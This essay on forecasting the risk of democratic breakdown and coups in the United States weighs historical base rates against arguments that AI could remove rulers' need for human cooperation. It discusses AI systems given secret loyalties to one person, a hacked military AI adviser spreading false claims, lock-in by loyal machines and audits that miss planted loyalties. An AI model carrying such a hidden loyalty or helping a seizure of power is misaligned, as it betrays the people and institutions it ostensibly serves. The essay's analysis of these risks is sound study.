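If the United States is in an episode of autocratization, as V-Dem's data indicate, the prior probability of breakdown is 14% a year, the rate at which democracies in such episodes have broken down. The midterms should lower this estimate. Suppose such an election is four times as likely in a democracy that will survive the next year as in one that will break down. The odds of breakdown then fall from 14:86 to 3.5:86, a probability of about 4%. A ratio of two would give 7.5%, and a ratio of ten would give 1.6%. Long democratic experience lowers the risk of breakdown during an episode,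 which is a reason to prefer the lower half of that range.

The experts' forecasts are more pessimistic. In July, the experts gave an average probability of 27% to unfair elections with weak checks in 2032, and 8% to a system in which voters cannot remove their leaders. If the United States is still a democracy now, the combined 35% chance of losing that status over six years works out to about 7% a year. This is probably too high, because the experts made the forecast before the midterms and have a record of pessimism. Many also think the country is already no longer a democracy.

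| Reading | Annual risk of breakdown |
|---|---|
| An ordinary old, rich democracy | 0.2–1% |
| A democracy in an episode, after the midterms | About 4% |
| Experts' July forecasts for 2032 | About 7% |

An estimate of about 2% a year seems reasonable for the rest of Trump's term, and anything from 1% to 4% is defensible. The 2% estimate is close to the 2.1% rate at which average democracies have entered episodes that ended in breakdown since the Cold War, and at least twice the earlier estimate for old democracies.

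A forecaster who accepts Polity's rating would already count the United States as a democratic breakdown. Adding that breakdown to the 100–500 independent years assumed earlier would double the estimated risk for other old democracies, such as Canada, to 0.4–2% a year. The midterms are evidence against Polity's rating but do not refute it, because Orbán also lost an election after V-Dem had classed Hungary as an autocracy.

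These ratings and forecasts all concern a takeover by elected leaders, so they give little reason to raise the prior of about 0.1% a year for a successful military coup in the United States.

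## Adjusting the rates for AI that replaces human cooperation

The American estimates, like every other rate so far, come from a world in which presidents and generals needed other people to carry out their orders. Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could end that dependence. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Nobody has seized or held a state without the cooperation of many people.
2. Some of those people refuse, which is part of the reason that so few seizures succeed.
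3. Advanced AI could do their work and obey one person.
4. The historical rates therefore understate the risk.

### Where the argument is weakest

Plotters may need fewer people than this suggests. Davidson and colleagues point out that a few battalions have been enough when nobody else intervened. Replacing those battalions with machines would help a plotter little. But the rest of the army still had to stand aside, and the civil service had to keep working for the new ruler, who could not collect taxes or guard prisons alone.

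It is harder to establish how much refusal to cooperate explains the rarity of coups in rich democracies. Coups may be rare there because almost nobody would gain from one, or because countries prone to coups lost their democracies before they grew rich. South Korea in 2024 shows that refusal can decide the outcome, but it is one case.

The prospect of refusal probably also deters coup attempts. More than four in five recorded self-coup attempts succeeded, so if refusal protects democracies from their leaders, it must do so mainly by discouraging leaders from trying. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a plotter in today's American armed forces could not suggest a coup without setting off alarms. If AI could replace the people who might refuse, the first sign might be more attempts.

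The argument is strongest for AI that replaces people completely. In *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a transcript of an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Davidson says that a leader whose AI only assists officials and soldiers still needs them. Less capable systems could help a leader with surveillance and censorship, but he would still depend on his own staff.

Complete replacement of soldiers by AI may also be difficult to exploit. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson admits that imagining one robot in place of each soldier is a simplification. A real automated army would have hundreds of different AI systems running different equipment. To gain secret control, a company would have to build it into all of them while military contractors reviewed the designs and security officers looked for foreign sabotage. Davidson does not know whether anyone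 could do this.

Even if AI can replace everyone a plotter needs, the balance of power might hardly change if legislators, courts and rival companies have equally good systems. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* lists several developments that would keep power spread out, such as strong commercial competition or laggards catching up after a lead in AI research fades. The conclusion therefore also depends on a few people controlling much better AI than everyone else, or controlling the AI that armies and governments use. Most of the disagreement about how far to adjust the rates is about how likely that is.

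### Attempts, success and holding

Davidson and colleagues give three ways AI could replace human cooperation. The first is an AI workforce that openly obeys one leader. In one of their scenarios, a popular president installs AI throughout the executive branch, with orders to put his directives first and make only minimal legal checks. Some officials resign, but he still replaces human staff with the loyal systems, which removes the people who might have delayed or leaked an order.

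Secret loyalties are harder to anticipate. A system with a secret loyalty appears to serve an institution but serves one person. The head of an AI company could replace its researchers with obedient AI and tell it to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation would build the same loyalty into its successor, and one of them would eventually design military systems. It would be too late for an army to start vetting those systems when it bought them.

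The third way is exclusive access to much more capable AI. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a company leader who diverted 1% of the computing power behind a frontier system could have the equivalent of a million hard-working people planning a takeover. In another scenario from Davidson and colleagues, a group of officers hacks an AI adviser that most of the military relies on. They use it to tell everyone at once that the coup already has broad support, which would make each commander more confident that the others will join.

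The table sorts these claims, and two about background conditions, by the quantity each would change.

| Claim | Attempts (a) | Success (s) | Holding (h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly loyal AI workforce | Higher: fewer people to recruit | Higher: fewer people can refuse | Higher: strikes lose their force and allies become replaceable |
| Secret loyalties | Higher: company leaders and foreign states could try | Higher if nobody finds the loyalty in time | Higher until someone can remove it |
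| Exclusive access | Higher: plotters expect to win | Higher: better planning, hacking and weapons | Higher while the lead lasts |
| Job losses and international tension | Higher | Little direct effect | Unclear |
| Governments funded by AI companies instead of workers | Higher for elected leaders | Higher: citizens have less leverage | Higher for the same reason |

The effect on attempts is the hardest to estimate, because AI would add plotters whom coup datasets exclude by definition. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a cyberattack on an automated army could give the attacker control of its weapons, whereas most attacks only destroy them. This would give foreign governments a new reason to attempt such an attack.

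### Democracy over five thousand years

The longer historical record is also a reason for caution about democracy's future. States first appeared about five thousand years ago, and until recently nearly all of them were autocracies. Some small Greek states were nearly democratic for a couple of centuries but did not stay that way. Democracy has been common for only about two hundred years, with a major reversal during that time, and other social trends have lasted that long and then ended. Witch-hunting, for example, spread quickly in Europe in the early sixteenth century and had almost vanished by the early eighteenth.

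This record alone is weak evidence about the risk to an existing democracy. It shows how common autocracy was, but most of the autocratic states had no democracy to lose. Some trends, including the spread of Christianity and Islam, have also lasted far longer than two centuries.

The record matters more if the conditions that allowed democracy to spread are about to disappear. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain democracy's spread by what elites stood to gain and lose. Landowners in farming societies feared voters, who could divide up their estates. Factory owners had less to fear, because factories are harder to divide and their owners can threaten to invest elsewhere. They also benefit from the public schools that voters want. Industry also gave ordinary people more power to hurt elites, through urban crowds, mass armies and strikes that disrupted long supply chains.

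Automation could reverse all of this. If machines do the work and the fighting, a strike or a refusal to serve would not hurt the elite, and educating the public would no longer raise profits. Many people might live on welfare payments, which would give them more reason to vote for heavy redistribution and give the owners of the machines more reason to stop them.

The evidence on income could support adjusting the rates in either direction. Democracies above Przeworski and Limongi's income threshold all survived, and automation should make countries richer. But Brownlee and Miao found that wealthy democracies endure only when their wealth does not come from oil or minerals. Davidson and colleagues compare revenue from AI to revenue from oil, because both let a government prosper without its citizens' work. If rich democracies have been safe because they needed educated workers, a fully automated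 democracy belongs in the same reference class as oil states, however rich it is.

The theory explains why elites gave up power in the past better than it explains how they would take it back. Voters in today's democracies still choose the people who write the rules for AI, and they could use that power before their labour loses its value. The theory also describes change over centuries, so it justifies only a small adjustment to a 30-year forecast.

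### Could a regime last indefinitely?

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that an institution with artificial general intelligence (AGI) could pursue fixed goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

The institution would store its goals in digital minds, which could judge situations that its founders never imagined, as a written constitution cannot. Copies in many places would protect those minds from accidents. If some systems' goals began to drift, the institution could restart an original version and ask it to decide, or take a majority vote. Suppose each copy independently makes a wrong decision 1% of the time. The chance that at least two of three copies are wrong is

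3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

With five copies, the chance of a wrong majority is about 0.001%. Majority voting works well against random hardware faults, but much less well against a mistake in the original training, because every copy would share it. Finnveden and his co-authors are confident that information can be preserved, but less confident that every source of drift can be prevented.

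They also review why past governments fell. AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might rebel, and medicine might end the problem of succession. They cite Anders Sandberg's analysis that the average dictator would rule only about four years longer without ageing, so ending rebellion would matter more than ending ageing.

Svolik's data on forced removals give a rough idea of how much more. Insiders accounted for 68% of them, and popular uprisings or public pressure for another 20%. The table starts from the 8.3% yearly failure rate of military and personalist regimes and removes these causes in turn.

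| What can still remove the ruler | Failure rate per year | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 30 years | Lasts 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, as in the past | 8.3% | 42% | 7% | 0.02% |
| Everything except insiders | 2.7% | 76% | 44% | 7% |
| Only assassins and foreign intervention | 1.0% | 91% | 74% | 37% |

This calculation is crude because it applies shares for individual rulers to whole regimes and ignores elections. It still shows that loyal machines could greatly extend a ruler's expected time in power without making it permanent. To stay in power permanently, the ruler would also have to be safe from every foreign power.

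Finnveden and his co-authors accept this condition. Their claim that an institution could remain stable for a million years or more assumes that it has uncontested economic and military dominance and was set up with the agreement of most of the world's major powers. They argue that such stability is feasible but mostly leave open how likely it is. A general who seized one country would not meet the condition, though Davidson thinks whoever took over the United States while it led in AI might be able to extend that control to the rest of the world.

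*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that concentrated power alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, because one must also explain why the available means of correction would fail. The ruler's own allies are one of those means. In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host suggested that senior members of China's Communist Party might block AI controls that would let a handful of leaders do without them. A new ruler is vulnerable in the same way until AI can replace their allies. For a ten-year forecast, raising h from 42% towards 76% therefore makes sense only if AI could do this soon after the seizure.

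### Davidson's 10% and a worked example

Davidson gave his best-known estimate in an interview first released as Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments* (2025) and transcribed by The Cognitive Revolution. Asked about the risk of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years, he guessed "10% or something" for the United States. Ignoring AI, he guessed "maybe around 2%" from existing political trends. He said there was some risk in the next five years but gave no figure.

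In the AXRP interview he again said 10%, this time without a time limit, and called the number "very made up". He reasoned that some steps towards a coup were fairly likely but that perhaps two had only a 40% chance each. The chance of both is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, and the remaining steps would lower the probability towards 10%. He then wondered whether the figure should be higher, since a coup could come from either a company or the government. If each route independently had a 10% chance, the probability of at least one coup would be 19%.

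An illustrative example shows what 10% over 30 years would require. Suppose a country has a 1% chance of an attempt each year and 10% of attempts succeed. The yearly chance of a successful seizure is 0.1%, and over 30 years it is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^30 ≈ 3%

A 10% chance over 30 years implies a yearly rate of

1 − 0.9^(1/30) ≈ 0.35%

This is 3.5 times the starting rate in the example. Davidson's adjustment is larger, because his 2% estimate without AI implies 0.07% a year, about a fifth of 0.35%.

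The next table changes the assumptions.

| Assumption | Attempts per year | Share that succeed | Chance over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 10% | 3% |
| Attempts double | 2% | 10% | 6% |
| Success rises to 35% | 1% | 35% | 10% |
| Success rises to 50% | 1% | 50% | 14% |
| Attempts double and success rises to 50% | 2% | 50% | 26% |
| The same, but for only 10 of the 30 years | 2%, then 1% | 50%, then 10% | 11% |
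| AI halves the success rate | 1% | 5% | 1.5% |

If the number of attempts stayed the same, AI would have to make 25 of every 90 failing attempts (28%) succeed to reach Davidson's figure. That assumption is not extreme if most attempts fail because people refuse to cooperate, but it is strong if most fail because of bad planning or because the leader escapes.

Timing matters as much as either rate. Davidson expects the danger to rise and then pass, because AI that protects the balance of power could eventually make democracies safer than they are now. If his 2% baseline applied throughout and all the additional risk fell within five years, the yearly chance in those years would be about 1.8%, or about 26 times his rate without AI. Forecasts for years outside that period should hardly change. Using 0.35% for every year would therefore understate the risk during those five years and overstate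 it in the others.

Changes in h would compound the increase. With a 3% chance of seizing power and a 42% chance of then holding it for ten years, the chance of a seizure that lasts is 1.2%. If AI raised the first two chances to 10% and 76%, the chance of a lasting seizure would be 7.6%, about six times as high.

### Reasons to adjust downward

AI could also lower the rates, since AI systems might refuse illegal orders more firmly than soldiers do. But someone has to settle what the law means in a crisis. Davidson and colleagues consider letting a committee decide, as courts do now, but point out that the committee could then stage a coup itself. If the AI systems decide instead, they could be vulnerable to loopholes that nobody foresaw. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing military AI on as many strange and disputed cases as possible before deploying it.

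Rival developers also offer protection. If one company's AI has a secret loyalty, a competitor's probably does not, so the second system could refuse to help and might expose the first. This protection weakens if one company pulls far ahead, or if every supplier builds its products with the same company's AI.

Detection of secret loyalties is still poor. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers planted secret loyalties in models of three sizes. Auditors who could study only the models' behaviour rarely found them, though they did better once they knew whom the models were loyal to. Checking the training data reliably identified the planted examples. This could help outsiders who have access to the data, but the head of a company might be able to keep it from them.

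Safeguards can be useful even if they would not stop a determined plotter. Davidson and colleagues expect many potential plotters to be opportunists, who would take an easy opportunity but would not spend years creating one. Removing easy opportunities would therefore lower both a and s. If safeguards removed half of the increase from 0.1% to 0.35% a year, the 30-year chance would be 6.5%.

Applying the same discount to Davidson's 10% would be double counting, because his reasoning already allows for the possibility that governments introduce checks in time and that secret control of an army proves too difficult.

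### Counting American backsliding twice

A similar error could make the American estimate much too high. The estimated risk of democratic breakdown in the previous section was about 2% a year for the rest of Trump's term, largely because checks on the president had weakened. Davidson gave the same weakness, fast AI progress and a lack of interest in regulating AI companies as reasons for his estimate of 10% over 30 years. Multiplying 2% by his fivefold adjustment would give 10% a year, or 96% over the same 30 years.

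The two starting rates also describe different events. A breakdown can mean unfair elections that the opposition later wins, as in Hungary. Davidson's 2% over 30 years is so much lower that he must mean a more complete seizure of power. His multiplier therefore does not apply to the rate of breakdown.

One way to avoid the error is to add the extra risk from AI instead of multiplying by it. Davidson's figures imply an increase of about 0.28 percentage points a year, which would raise the American estimate from 2% to 2.3%. This may be too low, because a president who faces weak checks can more easily demand loyal AI, so the two dangers reinforce each other. For the two years left in Trump's term, a figure near 2.3% still seems much more reasonable than 10%, since the most dangerous routes require machines that can fully replace soldiers and officials. For the 2030s, a forecaster would need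 to reassess how strong the checks on the president are and how far the army has automated, because the 2% estimate was not meant to apply that far ahead.

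## Objections to using political history as the comparison

Adding Davidson's estimate to an American base rate assumes that the base rate is a useful starting point. Several writers doubt this, arguing that the choice of past cases is arbitrary or that AI would make those cases irrelevant. Others think history is a better guide than most AI forecasters suppose.

### Every case belongs to many classes

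The United States is a rich, old democracy that is, by V-Dem's measure, in decline. Each of these descriptions puts it in a different reference class with a different base rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

| Reference class | Event | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies in an episode of autocratization | Breakdown | 14% |
| All democracies, 1993–2019 | Start of an episode that ends in breakdown | 2.1% |
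| All countries since 1950 | Successful coup | 2% |
| All democracies, past decade | Successful self-coup | 1.4% |
| All countries, past decade | Successful coup | 0.8% |
| Democracies with income above $6,055 | Breakdown | 0.14% |
| Countries with no earlier coup attempt, past decade | Successful coup | 0.1% |
| Democracies at least 50 years old | Breakdown | 0.09% |

The United States belongs to every class in the table, yet the highest rate is more than 150 times the lowest. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach's traditional rule is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. The rule doesn't settle which class to use for the United States, because "old democracy" and "democracy in an episode" are both fairly narrow and neither contains the other. Old democracies in an episode are a narrower class, but there are too few of them to give a reliable rate.

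In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Alan Hájek (2007) argues that the problem also affects people who don't define probability as a frequency. Someone who treats probability as a degree of belief can avoid it only by saying very little about which beliefs are reasonable. He answers that all probabilities are conditional. An American coup has one probability given that the country is rich and another given that it is in decline, but no single probability independent of such conditions. He concedes that this leaves open which one a person should act on.

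Some of the spread in the table arises simply because the rows count different events. Rates for successful coups alone run from 0.1% to 2%. The worldwide rates at the top of that range are easy to reject for the United States because they average it with countries like Niger. The range for breakdowns is still very wide, but much of it reflects a factual dispute about whether the American decline is continuing, which later evidence can help settle.

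Past data can also help to choose between classes. Akaike's information criterion, a statistical score that legal scholars have considered for the same problem in court, rewards a set of classes for fitting past events and penalizes it for each extra rate:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of rates, L is the probability of the observed events given those rates, and a lower score is better. For the 14 successful coups in the decade from December 2016, using separate rates for countries with and without an earlier coup attempt improves the score by about 8.5 points over a single worldwide rate, which is clear evidence for the split. Giving the United States its own rate because it is home to the leading AI companies worsens the score by about 2 points.

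That second result doesn't show that hosting AI companies is irrelevant to future risk, because a score based on past coups can't reflect a distinction that has not yet mattered. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* similarly argues that statistical tools reduce the reference class problem for someone making many predictions at once but cannot solve it for an individual case. Such tools can therefore help with yearly coup forecasts for 179 countries, but they can't determine the right reference class for an AI-enabled coup in the United States.

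### If the old causes disappear

Historical rates might no longer be informative if AI ended rulers' need for other people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) says this need's importance is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a state without it. A reader of one online post about AI takeover went further. He or she called the differences between advanced AI and any past case "overpowering" and warned that base rates could create a false sense of security.

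Some of the old causes would still apply, however. Plotters would fear punishment, rivals and foreign governments would have reasons to stop them, and a small force would need larger ones to stand aside. 80,000 Hours cites a 1967 coup in Dahomey (now Benin) that took 60 troops and a 1981 coup in Ghana that took ten soldiers. Until machines had replaced the larger forces too, a plotter with a few hundred loyal machines would also need those forces to stand aside.

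A forecaster can separate the part of the risk that history describes from the part it does not. Let q be the probability that, by a given year, AI has replaced the people a plotter needs. If r₀ is the yearly rate of successful seizures before that change and r₁ the rate after it, the overall rate is

(1 − q) × r₀ + q × r₁

The table uses the prior of 0.1% for a rich, old democracy as r₀ and two invented values for r₁.

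| Chance that AI has replaced the people needed (q) | Overall rate if r₁ is 2% | Overall rate if r₁ is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.12% | 0.20% |
| 5% | 0.20% | 0.60% |
| 50% | 1.05% | 5.05% |

The historical rate makes up at least half of the total when q is 1%, but at most 5% when q is 50%. In the second case, the forecast depends almost entirely on a number that no dataset contains. The objection is therefore weak for the next few years and becomes stronger as armies and governments automate.

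80,000 Hours reports that Metaculus forecasters gave a 30% chance that a G20 country would field a lethal weapon system with no human in the loop by 2030. Replacing an army and a civil service would take far more than one such system, so q for 2030 should be well below 30%.

### Companies and AI systems as the ones taking power

Coup datasets do not cover seizures of power by companies or AI systems. There are corporate precedents, such as the East India Company's conquest of Bengal with its own army in the eighteenth century, but they are too few and too old to give a useful base rate.

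A company might not need soldiers to take power. 80,000 Hours describes how one could become so rich that governments could no longer enact decisions it opposed. In the extreme case, it would outgrow everyone else until it controlled nearly all the world's resources. It would probably need more than half of world output before it could do this alone. Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, takes in the equivalent of about 0.6% of world output. If a company of that size doubled its output every year relative to the rest of the world, it would reach half in a little over seven years. Governments would have time to tax it or break it up, unless it had already captured them.

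If a company's leader seized a state by force, much of the historical evidence would apply again. The new ruler would have to deal with rivals, allies and foreign powers like any other, so records of how long rulers last would still help to estimate h. They would not provide a, the rate of attempts. A forecaster should estimate a separate rate for companies and add the resulting risk to the risk from generals and presidents, because multiplying a military coup rate would base the estimate on a different group of plotters.

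AI systems that act for themselves need other comparisons. The Effective Altruism Forum post mentioned at the start, which used the fate of other species, collects several. For each comparison, it averages estimates of the probability of human extinction over 50 years, the share of humanity's resources that AI would control, or both.

| Reference class | Extinction | Share of resources |
|---|---|---|
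| Arrival of a newly capable species | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Other alleged threats of human extinction, such as asteroids | 0.005% | – |
| Governments and corporations, compared with individuals | – | 20% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening or major | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| AI systems to date | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Serious defects in consumer products | 2.3% | – |

Combining the classes in different ways gives a prior for extinction by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages of 0.03–4%. For AI control of resources, the range is 5–60% and the averages are 16–26%. The resource figures describe how much AI systems would control, not the probability of a takeover, because people might still decide what those systems do, according to the post.

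The estimates are rough, as the author says, and some depend heavily on what counts as a case. No invention has yet caused human extinction, so the inventions class uses a relative of Laplace's rule. After n threatening inventions without an extinction, the chance for the next one is

0.5 / (n + 1)

Counting 7 threatening inventions gives about 6%, and counting 80 gives 0.6%. Anyone can reach either figure through judgments such as whether the railway once seemed threatening. The 30.5% average for AI systems to date must be wrong, because the lowest estimate in that class is 34.3%.

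These classes support taking extinction from AI seriously, but not treating it as the most likely outcome. They are much less useful for estimating whether an AI system will seize a particular state, since none of them includes a similar event. An extinction risk of 4% over 50 years is about 0.08% a year. This is close to the coup prior for a rich democracy, but only by coincidence, since the two numbers describe different events.

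### Power that shifts without a seizure

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their governments even if nobody tried to take it from them. As AI replaces citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, governments would have less reason to respond to them. Competition would speed the process, because a country or company that insisted on slower human decisions would fall behind rivals that didn't.

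Changes in the economy and the state could reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of the money lobbying for rules that let them replace more. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and interpret existing ones.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent and no single defining event, so it would not appear in a dataset of coups. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, the executives of two AI companies could by 2035 seize control of the council that runs American AI development. They never try, because their AI systems already steer every major decision.

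Coup counts could fall while the risk rises. Kulveit and colleagues expect automated security forces to predict and suppress unrest, so coups and uprisings might become rarer while citizens lost their influence. A forecaster who lowered the risk after a quiet decade would then be treating a symptom of that loss as evidence of safety. V-Dem's experts might notice weaker oversight of the government, but a score that depends heavily on free elections could stay high for years.

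A coup prior leaves out the gradual loss of democratic control, but that does not make it wrong as an estimate of coups. Forecasters who want the total risk need a separate estimate for the gradual route. They have no events to count, but they can watch the conditions that are supposed to cause it. Labour's share of American output has stayed near 60% for more than a century, so a lasting fall would be informative. A fall in the share of taxes that comes from workers would be too.

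The oil states discussed earlier are probably the closest historical comparison. But Norway was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government depends less on its citizens' work. Retired people in many democracies also have considerable political influence because they vote, although few of them work. No past case shows whether votes would still protect people if almost no one worked and machines enforced the law.

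*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. If mass unemployment caused a political backlash or disrupted the economy that pays for AI, progress might slow. Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate this, arguing that the economy could keep growing by serving AI systems instead of human consumers. They call the risk substantial but give no probability for it, and there is too little evidence to estimate one.

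### If AI spreads like earlier technologies

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, by contrast, think AI will resemble earlier technologies more than most AI forecasters expect. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare it to electricity and the internet and predict that its largest effects will take decades. They expect this delay because new methods have to become useful products, people have to learn to use them, and organizations have to adapt. Factories had electric power for nearly 40 years before it clearly raised productivity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked.

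Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. Use has grown greatly since then, but in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they say a breakthrough in capabilities should not make readers more sceptical of their view, because the main obstacles are outside the technology.

If they are right about armies and governments too, q stays close to zero for decades. The prior for a successful coup in a rich, old democracy would then remain about 0.1% a year, or 3% over 30 years, and adjusting it for AI would be a mistake.

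If AI is a normal technology, the risk from elected leaders would need more attention. Narayanan and Kapoor say that concentration of power, democratic backsliding and mass surveillance would then become "far more important" than catastrophic risks. They expect people and organizations to use AI to advance their own interests, which would amplify existing instabilities. This supports starting from the historical rates of backsliding and raising them modestly, though they give no probabilities to show by how much.

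"AI as Normal Technology" explicitly leaves out military AI, which is its weak point for coup forecasting. Much of its evidence about slow adoption comes from hospitals, factories and offices, where regulation, liability and old habits delay change. A government can buy weapons for a whole army at once, and fear of a rival can lead it to accept risks that a hospital would not. Military adoption could still be slow, because armies test equipment for years and have to retrain people, but the essay does not establish this.

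*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. For example, an army that replaced its soldiers with AI over 30 years would end up with no more people able to refuse orders than one that did so in three, though legislators would have much longer to respond.

The evidence on speed is mixed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but that the lack of a clear economy-wide effect could mean either slow adoption or an early stage of rapid change. In a survey of AI researchers cited by 80,000 Hours, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not reach a 50% chance of all jobs being fully automated until 2116. Recent progress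 makes both dates look late. The gap between them still suggests that many researchers expect adoption to lag far behind ability, although differences in the wording of the two questions may explain part of it.

Recent results cast some doubt on one of Narayanan and Kapoor's more specific predictions, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. Three AI systems have since ranked in the top ten of Metaculus tournaments. They have not beaten the best human teams, and a forecasting tournament is much easier to automate than a ministry, so this is only weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI adoption.

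### Setting a prior without a trusted class

A forecaster who accepts these objections and trusts none of the historical classes could start at 50%, on the grounds that nothing favours either answer. An essayist who had written about democracy's future considered this option in an exchange with a reader. He had given an 80% chance that a substantially smaller share of people would live under proper democracy, provided that people still existed and made some important political decisions. He saw a somewhat stronger case for abandoning base rates and starting from 50/50 if digital copies of human minds had largely replaced biological people, though he still thought history was relevant.

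In his case, 50/50 was the more optimistic number, but assuming 50/50 odds would raise the estimated probability of an American coup over 30 years from 3% to 50%. An appeal to ignorance can move a forecast far in either direction, so it is not automatically cautious.

The result also depends on how the forecaster words the question. A 50% chance of a seizure of power over 30 years is about 2.3% a year, while a 50% chance every year makes one almost certain within a decade. Giving equal odds to "seizure" and "no seizure" makes a seizure 50% likely, but giving equal odds to seizure by a general, seizure by a president, seizure by a company and no seizure makes it 75% likely. A forecaster who knows nothing has no reason to prefer either list, so 50% is as arbitrary as 75%.

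Blending several reference classes uses more information, but the forecaster has to choose the weights and how to average. For the species class in the forum post, an ordinary weighted average gives an extinction risk of 6.7%, while a geometric average, which is less affected by a few high values, gives 0.5%. Adding a class that closely resembles one already in the blend also gives extra weight to the same evidence. Forecasters can test their weights against later events for ordinary coups but not for AI-enabled ones, where they can at best publish the weights and show how much the answer changes with them.

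Narayanan and Kapoor warn that mixing their view with the scenario *AI 2027*, which they treat as a rival worldview, risks an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". The warning applies to combining assumptions within one story, such as armies that automate overnight in a world where adoption takes decades, but not to averaging the final probabilities. If the chance of a coup over 30 years is 3% on one consistent view and 11% on another, a forecaster who thinks each view equally likely to be right should say 7%. Neither view implies a steady risk at that level, however. The risk stays low throughout on the view that adoption is slow, while on the other view most of it falls within about ten years, so a government preparing for a possible coup needs to know both figures as well as the average.

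The remaining option is to ignore past frequencies and estimate the chance of each step a plotter would have to complete. This makes assumptions visible, but the estimate can depend largely on how many steps the plan is divided into. A plan with three steps, each given a 70% chance, has a 34% chance of success. If the same plan is divided into six steps and each is still given 70%, the estimate falls to 12%. Smaller steps should get higher probabilities, but people may not raise them enough. Leaving out a route to power also makes the total too low.

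Reasoning from mechanisms also uses reference classes. To estimate whether technicians would refuse to arm a plotter's drones, a forecaster would probably look at how often soldiers and officials have refused illegal orders. This evidence is more useful than a count of past coups for estimating r₁, the rate after automation, because some human roles may survive. The historical rate remains the better source for r₀. Combining the two rates through q still requires judgement, but someone who expects slow automation can lower q without rejecting the coup data or the analysis of what machines would change.
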